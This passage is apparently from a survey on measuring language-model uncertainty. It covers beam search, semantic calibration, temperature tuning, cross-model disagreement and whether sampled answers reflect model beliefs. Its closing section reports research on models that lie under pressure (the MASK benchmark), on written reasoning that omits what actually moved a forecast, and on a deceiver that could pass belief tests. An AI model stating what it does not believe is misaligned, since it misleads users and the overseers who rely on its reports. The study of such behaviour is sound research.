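The paper concludes that m above 1 − 1/(2√M), or 0.842 for ten responses, is always enough. This doesn't follow, because the calculation uses the largest possible σ, and random sampling is more accurate when σ is smaller. Suppose the ten beam responses have a total probability of 0.9 and all mean Paris, while everything else means Rome. Beam search gives Paris a share of 1, so its squared error is 0.010. Ten random answers have a lower expected squared error, 0.009, even though m is 0.9. A safe threshold is M/(M + 1), which is 0.909 for ten responses.

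Only 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions met even the lower threshold. The proportion fell from 40.9% for two-token answers to 2.2% for six-token answers. Beam search can still do better below the threshold if the omitted responses resemble the included ones. Fadeeva and colleagues report consistent improvements in uncertainty scores across six question-answering datasets.

An earlier test by Kuhn and colleagues had the opposite result. A randomized form of beam search had an AUROC of 0.735, compared with 0.758 for ordinary sampling. They suggested that the beam search concentrated too much on the most likely strings. The newer method differs by guaranteeing distinct responses and weighting them by probability, so the earlier result doesn't rule it out.

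The main danger of using beam search to estimate a claim distribution is that it favours claims with a few likely wordings, a bias that counting random answers doesn't have. Suppose "Rome" has a probability of 0.4 as one string, and Paris has 0.6 divided equally among 20 wordings. If beam search returns the ten most probable strings, it finds "Rome", with 0.40, and nine wordings of Paris, with a total of 0.27. Rescaling these totals to sum to 1 gives Rome a share of 0.60 and Paris 0.40, which reverses their true order.

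The researcher can avoid this mistake by leaving the totals as they are. The ten strings account for 0.67 of the probability, and the other 0.33 could belong to either claim or to neither. So Rome's share is between 0.40 and 0.73, and Paris's is between 0.27 and 0.60. These ranges overlap, so we can't yet tell which claim has the larger share. To help decide, the researcher could also sample answers at random and use the beam totals as minimums in a Bayesian estimate.

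## Whether a claim's share matches its chance of being right

If Paris has a share of 0.7, the model answers Paris 70% of the time. That share is useful as a measure of confidence only if claims with a share of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. Some researchers have found that the shares match accuracy closely, at least for certain models. Others object that the shares measure only how much a model's answers agree, and that answers can agree and still be wrong.

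### What calibration requires

*Semantic calibration* compares the share of a model's leading answer class with how often that class is correct. Take every question on which the leading class has a share of 0.7. If the class is correct on 70% of them, and the same match holds at every other share, the model is perfectly calibrated on that set of questions. With c as the leading class's share, this means

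P(leading class is correct | c) = c

The share depends on how the collapsing function B sorts the responses, so *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* defines calibration relative to B.

The definition covers only the leading class. Suppose a model always gives one claim a share of 0.6 and another 0.4. If the first is right 60% of the time and the second never is, the model is still perfectly calibrated by this definition. Nakkiran and colleagues consider it too much to expect every share to be calibrated at once. A model can therefore be well calibrated even if the shares in its claim distribution can't all be read as the probability that each claim is true.

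Calibration also differs from AUROC, the measure behind most of the results so far. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with one right answer and one wrong one. A confidence of 0.5 in each is perfectly calibrated but doesn't rank the right answer above the wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5. Confidences of 0.99 in the right answer and 0.9 in the wrong one give an AUROC of 1, but they are far too high for a model that is right half the time.

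### Why predicting tokens could produce calibration

A *base model* has gone through only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This training reduces the loss, which is the negative log probability of the actual text and is defined without reference to claims. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration can emerge anyway, because a miscalibrated model could easily lower its loss.

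Suppose the leading class has a share of 0.7 on many questions but is correct on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every string in that class by 0.86, and of every other string by 1.33, lowers the leading share to 0.6. The average loss falls by 0.023 per answer. The argument that training would find such improvements has three steps, with different levels of support:

1. **Calibration means that no such improvement remains.** This step has a proof. For any B, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if it can't lower its expected loss by rescaling the leading class by an amount that depends on its share. A more general theorem covers models that are nearly calibrated.
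2. **Base models make the improvements that are easy to learn.** This is an assumption. Earlier theoretical work proved a weaker version, in which training a slightly larger network finds the improvements that a smaller one could represent.
3. **The improvement is easy if the model can predict its own answer.** The proof here covers only whether the model could represent the change, not whether training would find it.

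The third step is needed because a model writes one token at a time. To make a Paris answer less likely, it has to lower the probability of "Paris" as the first token and raise that of "Rome". It should leave the probability of a neutral opening such as "The capital" unchanged if the chance of ending with Paris is still 0.7 after those words. The model therefore needs an estimate of what it will eventually answer, but it doesn't need the correct answer. Given these estimates throughout the response, a small circuit could compute the new token probabilities.

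The theory predicts calibration for base models that answer directly. It makes no such prediction for models later trained with a different kind of loss, such as those trained on human preferences. Step-by-step reasoning can also disrupt the mechanism behind calibration, because a model usually can't predict its answer to a hard problem before working through it.

The questions must also resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the shares to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, for example, a test built around common misconceptions. A model that has learned to repeat a popular error could give it a large share.

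### Results by model and response style

The experiments included more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. The SimpleQA questions were difficult for earlier OpenAI models. Each prompt included five worked examples, and the sampling temperature was 1.

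Calibration error here is the average gap between the leading claim's share of the answers and its accuracy, after smoothing over nearby shares. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a short phrase or a full sentence. This held on all four datasets and even for models with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

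The full-sentence result is the more striking one, since sentences spread a claim's probability over many more strings than short phrases do. The next table gives the errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2:

| Type of model and response | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, full sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
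| Base, step-by-step reasoning | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Instruction-tuned, full sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruction-tuned, step-by-step reasoning | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error near 0.5 means the leading share and accuracy differ by about 50 percentage points. The instruction-tuned models had errors of about 0.95 with short answers, but those figures are hard to interpret because Qwen models sometimes reasoned at length when the prompt asked for only the answer, and the researchers discarded mathematics responses to such prompts if they were longer than about 15 characters.

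The smoothing also limits how much a very low error can show. An error of 0.02 guarantees only that the shares are within 0.07 of some perfectly calibrated set, by the researchers' measure of distance.

Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. On GSM8K, the leading answer was almost always right, but its share was often well below 1. If every leading answer had a share of 0.6 and was correct, the calibration error would be 0.4. This error wouldn't make majority voting less accurate, but someone who read 0.6 as the chance of being right would distrust good answers. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

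Instruction tuning can involve more than one kind of training, and a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B helps to separate their effects. The base version and a version trained on example responses had learned with the same type of loss, and both were better calibrated than the third. The third version had also gone through *direct preference optimization*, a method that makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones, and it was significantly miscalibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models, but the results match what the theory predicts.

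Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly with the small add-on that predicts a model's canonical answers from the question alone. They trained one on GSM8K for each combination of five Qwen2.5 base models and three response styles. Where the add-on predicted the answers well, the model was also well calibrated. The poor results came from step-by-step reasoning and from the smallest model's full-sentence answers.

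This test needs no answer key, so it could help detect miscalibration on questions without known answers. But the correlation is based on only 15 data points, and most of the poorly calibrated ones involve reasoning, so it could reflect some other effect of reasoning. The experiments with reasoning also used only mathematics questions, so they don't show whether reasoning disrupts calibration on factual questions.

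There is strong evidence that shares are meaningful measures of confidence for base models that answer directly. That evidence doesn't necessarily apply to the assistants most people use, which have had further training and often reason before answering.

### The objection that agreement is not correctness

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty are a form of unsupervised clustering, which groups data without labels that show the right answer. Semantic entropy groups answers explicitly, and graph-based methods do much the same by estimating how many groups the links between answers form. Chen and colleagues regard P(True), which doesn't compare separate answers, as testing whether an answer falls in a region of internal states that the model associates with high confidence.

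Clustering can show that answers are similar, but not that they are correct. Ten answers of "Sydney" for the capital of Australia have an entropy of 0, and so do ten of the correct answer, "Canberra". Better grouping can't distinguish the two cases, because the grouping is already perfect in both. Chen and colleagues conclude that such scores can create false confidence in medicine, law and other fields where errors have serious consequences.

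They also tested whether different methods flag the same questions. For Qwen2.5-32B, they took the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain and measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on either:

| Methods compared | Top 10% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and a graph-based score | 0.134 | 0.266 |
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 | 0.229 |
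| Graph-based score and P(True) | 0.224 | 0.404 |
| Two random lists (calculated) | 0.053 | 0.176 |

The top tenth of answers flagged by semantic entropy and the top tenth flagged by P(True) overlapped by only about 15%, where random lists would overlap by 10%. The methods therefore don't measure one common quantity, and the choice of method largely determines which answers a user would be told to check. The low overlap doesn't show that all the methods are poor at detecting errors, since two methods could each find different errors.

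Chen and colleagues exempt some methods from the criticism, including classifiers trained on answers marked right or wrong, which have a direct link to correctness, and ensembles, which compare separately trained models. They recommend supervised methods, tests that focus on confident errors, and checks of individual facts against outside evidence. However, the supervised method that Farquhar and colleagues tested did worse on questions from an unfamiliar dataset.

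### What the objection leaves standing

Farquhar and colleagues claimed to detect only confabulations, not false answers that a model repeats every time. Such answers therefore don't count against their claim, but they still matter to a user who sees low entropy and wants to know whether to trust the answer.

Another reply is that calibration is a property of a set of questions. If 100 leading claims each have a share of 0.9 and the model is calibrated, about ten of them are wrong, but the shares don't show which ten. A single confident error therefore doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated, just as one dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 90% chance of rain.

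Confident errors count against calibration if they are too common. A calibrated model can't be wrong about a claim whose true share is 1. But ten matching answers don't prove that the true share is 1, because a claim with a share of 0.9 produces ten matching answers 35% of the time. Even a calibrated model should therefore make a few errors on questions where all ten answers match. A model that got 20 out of 100 such questions wrong would almost certainly be overconfident.

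The dispute is therefore largely about how often models repeat false answers. The term "clustering" describes how the method computes the score, but not this rate. For base models, the training loss gives a reason to expect agreement and correctness to match on average, and in the experiments they do. The overconfidence of many instruction-tuned models supports Chen and colleagues.

Good calibration across a whole test can hide shares that are too high in one subject. Suppose half the questions are about geography and half about medicine, and every leading claim has a share of 0.8. If all the leading claims about geography are right and 60% of those about medicine are, the test as a whole is perfectly calibrated, but the shares for medicine are 20 points too high. Nakkiran and colleagues expect a base model to be calibrated on each group of questions separately if it can easily tell the groups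 apart. It can probably tell geography from medicine, but perhaps not popular misconceptions from popular facts.

### Tuning the sampling temperature

Changing the temperature is a simple way to repair overconfidence. The software divides the model's scores for the possible tokens by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so higher temperatures spread the probability more evenly. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.55 and 0.45 at a temperature of 2.

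Lamb and colleagues chose one temperature for each model and dataset by training on questions with known answers. They tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, sampled ten answers per question, and grouped them with an entailment classifier. The following calibration errors use the share of answers in the leading class, with the temperatures as the paper labels them:

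| Model and dataset | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.5 | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 |
| Qwen, SQuAD | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 |

Tuning greatly reduced the error on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. It did not reduce the error on SQuAD, where the models could read the relevant passage and answered about 95% of questions correctly.

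The labels for the two fixed temperatures may be swapped. Qwen was right on only about a third of Natural Questions, so an error of 0.487 must come mainly from overconfidence. Lowering the temperature should make overconfidence worse, yet the paper lists a smaller error at 0.5 than at 1.0. If the labels are swapped, the improvement over ordinary sampling at 1.0 is smaller. Llama's error would fall from 0.070 to 0.049 on TriviaQA and from 0.158 to 0.057 on Natural Questions.

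A single temperature also did better than more flexible methods. On TriviaQA, Llama's error was 0.084 with a separate temperature for each token and 0.078 with a separate adjustment for each word in the vocabulary. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the separate token temperatures are fitted to filler words that have little to do with the answer.

Tuning can also improve AUROC. On SQuAD, it raised the AUROC of Qwen's leading share from 0.618 at the better fixed temperature to 0.726, although the calibration error rose slightly. Taking the final answer from the leading class also helped. With tuning, this gave Qwen's entropy an AUROC of 0.780 on SQuAD, compared with 0.707 when the final answer came from a separate response that always used the most likely token.

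Some of the measured overconfidence comes from the small samples. If two claims each have a true share of 0.5, the leading claim's share averages 0.62 in samples of ten answers and 0.56 in samples of 50. In a test with Llama on Natural Questions, calibration improved as the number of answers rose from five to 25, and most of the gain came by about ten.

Tuning the temperature takes little compute but needs labelled questions. Lamb and colleagues say a small set is enough, though their own training sets had about 60,000 questions each, from the same dataset as the test. Tuning corrects the average level of confidence, but most errors that the model makes consistently keep a high probability. If a false answer has a probability of 0.99 and there is only one alternative, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers that probability only to about 0.96.

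### Disagreement between models

A different repair compares the answers of several models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, sample two responses from each of five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all from different developers. They compute three scores for the model under test:

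- **Disagreement with itself** is 1 minus the average similarity between its own responses.
- **Total uncertainty** is 1 minus the average similarity between its responses and those of all five models, including its own.
- **Disagreement between models** is the second score minus the first.

Suppose one model always answers "Sydney" and the other four always answer "Canberra", with a similarity of 1 for matching answers and 0 for different ones. Semantic entropy would miss the first model's error because the model's disagreement with itself is 0. Comparing the models reveals the error, because the first model's average similarity to all five, including itself, is 0.2. Its total uncertainty is therefore 0.8, all of it from disagreement between models.

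Hamidieh and colleagues found this pattern in real answers. Disagreement between models separated wrong answers from right ones most clearly when the model under test agreed with itself. Even among the 5% of answers where that model disagreed with itself least, wrong answers had significantly more disagreement between models than right ones. The separation weakened as models became less consistent, probably because their inconsistency was already a sign of error.

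Across the five models and ten tasks, including factual questions, mathematics, translation and summaries, total uncertainty ranked answers by their risk of error better than disagreement within one model did. It was also a better guide to which questions a model should decline to answer. Both scores used ten responses, so neither had the advantage of more samples.

The method can't detect an error that all the models share. If all five answered "Sydney", disagreement would be 0. Such errors are quite likely on questions about popular misconceptions, because the models probably learned from overlapping text. A model would also get a score of 0.8 if it were right and the other four were wrong. The method works best when there is one correct answer, since models that name different but equally good headache drugs would appear to disagree.

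Total uncertainty is a score for ranking answers, so a value of 0.8 doesn't mean that the answer has an 80% chance of being wrong. Converting the score into that probability would require a further step with labelled questions.

### Why a calibration error needs its classes

A low calibration error can result from very coarse classes. Suppose a model answers questions about when people were born, and a researcher groups the same answers in four ways:

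| Classes | Leading share | Leading class correct | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.30 | 30% | 0 |
| Decade | 0.60 | 60% | 0 |
| Century | 0.95 | 95% | 0 |
| One class for everything | 1.00 | 100% | 0 |

All four groupings are perfectly calibrated, but a confidence of 0.95 in the century does not help someone who needs the year. The last row would be the same for any model, including one that guesses at random. A calibration error is therefore informative only alongside the definition of the classes and the accuracy under that definition.

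Merging classes cannot lower the leading share, because the old leading class keeps or gains probability. Merging usually raises accuracy too, since a larger class is more likely to include the correct answer. The exception is when two smaller classes combine to overtake a correct one.

Grouping answers more broadly can raise confidence without raising accuracy. Suppose a model's leading year has a share of 0.5 and is right half the time, so the model is calibrated by year. Its other answers all fall in the same decade as the leading year, but whenever that year is wrong, the true year is in a different decade. Grouping by decade raises the leading share to 1, but accuracy stays at 50%. The calibration error therefore rises from 0 to 0.5, even though the model's answers haven't changed.

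The marking rule also has to match the classes. In the BSkyB example, "1998" has a share of 0.4 if every detail counts and 0.9 if only the year does. A lenient marker would accept either class as correct, so using it with the strict classes on many such questions would make the model look severely underconfident. Lamb and colleagues found that ordinary marking rules wrongly rejected full dates when the reference gave only a year, so they accept any date within that year.

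Their marking is lenient in another way. They take up to four responses from the leading class and count the class as correct if any of them matches the reference. This makes the result less sensitive to wording, but it can hide a false merge. If "Paris" and "Rome" end up in one class, the mistake raises the leading share, and the whole class counts as correct if just one of the four responses is a correct "Paris".

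## Whether the distribution shows what the model believes

Calibration measures how well a model's answers match the facts, not whether the model believes them. An overconfident person still believes what they say. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for language models. A model may actually hold a badly calibrated probability, or state one that has little to do with its decisions.

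At least three quantities could count as a model's degree of belief. Suppose a researcher wants to measure how strongly a model believes that a patient has kidney disease. The researcher can sample ten answers and count how many are yes, ask the model to state a probability, or offer it bets and infer a probability from the ones it accepts. A bet that gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise has a positive expected gain when the probability of disease is above 1/(r + 1). Suppose eight of the ten answers are yes and the model states a probability of 0.6, but it accepts the bet at r = 4 and refuses it at r = 2. If it chooses bets only to maximize expected points, its choices imply a probability between 0.20 and 0.33. The claim distribution records only the share of sampled answers that are yes, so it can't show that the three quantities disagree.

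### Belief as a long-run frequency

One way to avoid the conflict is to define belief by answer frequency alone. Dai and colleagues write that the frequency of the responses converges to the model's belief distribution as the number of samples grows. On this account, the long-run share of answers that assert a claim is the model's degree of belief in it, regardless of what the model states or how it bets.

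The definition suits their purpose of measuring how much a retrieved document raises the probability of the correct claim. The shares also add up to 1, as degrees of belief in competing answers should.

The proofs rely on assumptions that the definition doesn't include. Dai and colleagues want their measure to be 0 for an irrelevant document, and argue that such a document adds no information about the answer, so the answer's probability stays the same. That is true of a consistent reasoner, but a language model may well change its answers after reading irrelevant text. They also assume that a model that knows the answer gives it a probability of 1, so a model that answers correctly 95% of the time would not count as knowing it.

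The shares also depend on the sampling temperature. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) sampled ten forecasts for each of 296 questions at each of ten temperatures. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model with extra training in predicting news events. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to about 1.6, the average share of the leading answer fell from 66% to 30%. Accuracy stayed near 37% and the model's stated confidence near 50%.

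If the strength of a belief is the share of answers that assert it, then changing the temperature more than halved the strength of the model's beliefs, although its accuracy and stated confidence stayed the same. One could define belief by the shares at temperature 1, where the software leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. That would make the definition precise, but it wouldn't explain why the shares at that temperature should count as what the model believes.

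### Standards from philosophy

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set four requirements for counting something in a model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, a belief should track the truth, fit with the model's other beliefs, work the same way across subjects, and help determine the model's output. Each requirement can be met to a different degree.

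They apply these requirements to representations inside the model, partly because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on language models. An experimenter can pay people according to the Brier score, so that someone who gives an event a probability of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't. Someone who actually believes the probability is 0.7 expects $0.79 from reporting 0.7 and only $0.75 from reporting 0.9, so they have a reason to report what they believe. A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

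Herrmann and Levinstein also reject the argument that language models only predict the next token and so can't have beliefs. A training objective doesn't determine how a system achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced successfully, and humans still came to track the truth about some things.

According to a rival view, *interpretationism*, a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. This view requires no particular internal state.

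A claim distribution is an output, not an internal representation, but the four requirements still suggest ways to test it. Calibration is one test of accuracy. One test of coherence is to ask about the same fact in two ways. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" 70% of the time when asked for the capital of Australia, but answers yes 95% of the time when asked whether Canberra is the capital. The two shares can't both be the model's degree of belief that Canberra is the capital.

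### The same question in different surroundings

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) tests whether a model's answers change when a question is preceded by a sentence that is on topic but gives no hint about the answer. For a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, the added sentence is "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career."

The main experiments covered 16 models and six test sets, with 30 answers to each original question and 30 with added sentences. A language model judged which answers were equivalent. The score, *cross-contextual consistency*, is 1 minus the distance between the two distributions of answers, and ranges from 0 to 1. For example, if the answers shifted from 80% Canberra and 20% Sydney to 50% each, the score would be 0.7 using total variation as the distance. Wu and colleagues mainly used another distance,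 maximum mean discrepancy, which also works for long answers and code.

These are the average AUROC scores for separating right answers from wrong ones:

| Test set | Agreement on the original prompt | Agreement across paraphrases | Cross-contextual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
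| SimpleQA (difficult facts) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| MMLU (school statistics) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |

The score needs no answer key, yet it did better than ordinary agreement on all six sets. Some of the gain may come from the second set of 30 answers. Paraphrases did worse than ordinary agreement every time, possibly because rewording a question can change its meaning.

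Wu and colleagues describe a model as a mixture of views, with each prompt drawing out one of them. If so, a share of 0.7 under one prompt may describe only one of those views.

Their score can miss some of this variation because it combines the answers from all the added sentences before comparing them with the originals. Suppose half the sentences raise Canberra's share from 0.8 to 1 and the other half lower it to 0.6. The combined share is still 0.8, so the score is a perfect 1 even though every sentence changed the answers. Comparing the answers for each added sentence separately would avoid this.

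Stable answers can also be wrong. On many of the statistics questions, models gave wrong answers whatever sentence came first. A stable error is evidence that the model holds a false belief.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, study whether confidence scores hold up when the wording changes. They tested ten scoring methods with 11 models on four sets of factual questions, and used GPT-4o to judge which answers were equivalent. A score should stay the same when only the instructions change (robustness) or when the same answer appears in different words (stability). It should change when the answer itself changes (sensitivity). These are some of the results on PopQA, averaged over the models, with 1 as the best possible value:

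| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| P(True) | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the answer's string | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Classifier that reads only the question's internal state | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence hardly depended on which answer the model had given. If stated confidence is 0.9 for both "Canberra" and "Sydney", the total is 1.8, so the two numbers can't both be degrees of belief in those claims. They are more like estimates of how easy the question is.

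High robustness is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation includes only prompts that produce the same answer as the default prompt. If six of ten prompts produce "Canberra" and four produce "Sydney", the calculation leaves out the four whenever the default answer is "Canberra".

Xia and colleagues left out methods based on agreement among samples, so they did not test the shares in a claim distribution. They point out that such methods give two different answers the same confidence if both appear equally often. But a claim distribution can't give both answers 0.9, because its shares sum to 1.

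### Why prompts need a shared list of claims

To compare distributions across prompts, a researcher has to pool the answers from all the prompts before grouping them, or reduce each answer to a canonical claim. Otherwise, a switch from 70% Canberra and 30% Sydney to the reverse could go unnoticed, because the entropy is 0.61 both times.

Short canonical answers don't always identify the claim. "No" in reply to "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" makes the same claim as "yes" in reply to "Is it false that Sydney is the capital of Australia?", so the canonical form has to be a full proposition. It also has to fix the level of detail, or a switch from full dates to years would look like a change of belief.

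Small samples can also make a stable model look unstable. If a claim's true share is 0.7 under both prompts, its shares in two samples of 30 answers differ by about 0.09 on average. The researcher should compare the difference between prompts with the difference between two samples from the same prompt.

Yamin and colleagues made this comparison for stated probabilities. In one version of the prompt, they told the model that it would be scored by squared error. This changed the probabilities stated by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 about as much as asking the original question again did, but it changed those stated by Llama 4 Scout much more.

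### Predicting decisions from one number

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether belief is useful for predicting what models do. If a model acts on a belief, a single hidden number for each case should predict its replies to many different prompts. The study used 500 cases in each of three settings, in which the model had to judge whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average.

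For each case, the model answered 16 prompts about the same unknown. It estimated how likely the unknown was in three of them and made a decision in the other 13. Twelve of the decisions came in matched groups of three. For example, acting when the probability is above 20% is equivalent to taking a bet that gains 4 points or loses 1, and to treating a missed case as 4 times as bad as a false alarm.

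The hidden number z lies between 0 and 1. Its relation to each decision is

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

where β is positive, so a higher z always makes the action more likely. Each decision prompt has its own α and β, but these stay fixed across cases. Smolin and Wilder estimated them from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred z from some of the model's replies and used it to predict the others.

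For highly capable models, these predictions put replies in the right order in 80% to 95% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. Less capable models were much harder to predict, and often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt presented the choice as a bet. The strongest models largely avoided this inconsistency.

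For the best models, one stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other replies combined. For example, if the other replies together ordered 90% of comparisons correctly, where chance is 50%, the stated probability alone would order more than 86% correctly. Asking these models for a probability is therefore almost as good for predicting their decisions as inferring one from many replies.

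This supports attributing beliefs to the model in the interpretationist sense. It doesn't show that the model contains a belief of the kind Herrmann and Levinstein describe, and a simple risk formula that determined all 16 replies would pass the same test. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Their method also provides no direct evidence about claim distributions, because it doesn't compare the share of sampled answers with the model's decisions.

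Another of their experiments shows why that share can be ambiguous. Two models reasoned about each case five separate times, then stated a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Suppose a claim has a share of 0.7 among answers that each follow their own reasoning. The claim distribution would be the same whether every run was 70% confident in the claim or 70% of runs became certain of it and the rest became certain of another.

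Yamin, Wilder and colleagues set stricter conditions for a stated probability. The first is that it should include all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of being ill, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses 40 of the 100 as ill and is right about 20 of them, while 10 of the other 60 are also ill. Half of the diagnosed patients are ill, compared with a sixth of the rest, so the model must have used information that it left out of the stated probability. The second condition is that actions suited to the illness should become more likely as the stated probability rises.

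The experiments covered GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, but many of the failures were small. Predicting illness from the decision as well as the stated probability, rather than from the probability alone, reduced the squared error by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. Rounding could explain part of this, since a model that states 0.3 for every risk between 0.25 and 0.35 may still act on differences within that range. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with a weaker version of the condition, and one failed.

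The stated probabilities were less coherent with one another. If half the patients in a group are over 50, and the model gives them a probability of 0.4 and the rest 0.2, it should give the whole group 0.3. The models typically missed this kind of average by much more than a statistical baseline did. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't always do well here.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that passes both decision tests behaves as some nearly rational agent that believes the stated probability would. This means only that the tests have failed to refute the model's report, and a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass them too.

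### Reading internal states

A model's internal state may provide evidence that its replies don't. Sarfati and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small classifier applied to a model's internal state, to predict whether each forecast would be right. The probe and the model's stated confidence separated right forecasts from wrong ones equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.76. But the probe was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% were right only 70% of the time.

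This doesn't show that the model believed the probe's figure. The probe learned from forecasts marked right or wrong, so it could have found signs of error that the model never used. Yamin and colleagues make the same objection to treating supervised probes as measures of belief.

A second experiment is more relevant to use. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompt or added misleading ones, then compared the changes in a probe's output with the changes in the model's stated probability. Across 1,792 cases, the sizes of the changes had a rank correlation of 0.57, and their directions matched 84% of the time. In the tests that removed an article, changes in the written reasoning had a correlation of only 0.22 with changes in the stated probability. Of the 460 removals that clearly moved the forecast, 107 left the reasoning unchanged.

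The internal state therefore reflected influences that were often missing from the reasoning. But both the probe's output and the forecast could depend on the changed article without one causing the other. A stronger test would be to alter the internal state directly and check whether the forecast changes. Herrmann and Levinstein count the ability to do this among the advantages of studying a model instead of a person.

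In another test, a larger forecaster had to answer without reasoning first. It gave its usual leading answer on 67% of questions, and its average confidence on each question hardly changed. This seems to conflict with the large effect of reasoning that Smolin and Wilder found, but averages over ten runs can stay the same even if reasoning leads individual runs to different probabilities.

### Telling a lie from an error

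A model may also assert something it doesn't believe. A model told to defend a company might deny a data breach in ten answers out of ten. The denial would have a share of 1 and the distribution would have an entropy of 0, even if the same model confirms the breach when asked neutrally.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate honesty from accuracy. Honesty is agreement between a model's statements and its beliefs, and accuracy is agreement between its beliefs and the facts. One prompt puts pressure on the model to say something false, and a separate question elicits its belief. Both replies are free text, so the comparison requires mapping them to the same proposition, such as "the company had a data breach". If there really was a breach, there are four possible results:

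| Belief from the separate question | Statement under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | Breach | Honest and accurate |
| No breach | No breach | Honest error |
| Breach | No breach | Lie |
| No breach | Breach | Lie that happens to be true |

A test that compared only the statement with the facts would confuse the honest error with the lie, and would accept the accidental truth.

Larger models were more accurate on the benchmark but no more honest. Most leading models in the study scored well on existing tests of truthfulness but showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. Intervening on the models' internal representations made them more honest. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

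*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark as more than 1,500 examples with six kinds of pressure. Some prompts ask for invented statistics or disinformation, some test whether a model stands by an earlier falsehood, and others ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. When the prompt supplies the facts, the benchmark includes no separate question about belief.

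Continuing a draft may not count as asserting what it says. A person who reads a false sentence aloud from a worksheet hasn't lied. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models distinguish saying a sentence from asserting it, using examples such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The philosopher G. E. Moore observed that such a sentence can be true but is absurd to assert, because asserting something presents the speaker as believing it.

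With reasoning switched on, the models accepted these sentences 53 percentage points more often when a character read the first part aloud than when she asserted the whole sentence. For ordinary sentences, the increase was only 6 points. The models could therefore tell reading from asserting in a story about someone else. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences. The experiment doesn't show that the models' own assertions express beliefs.

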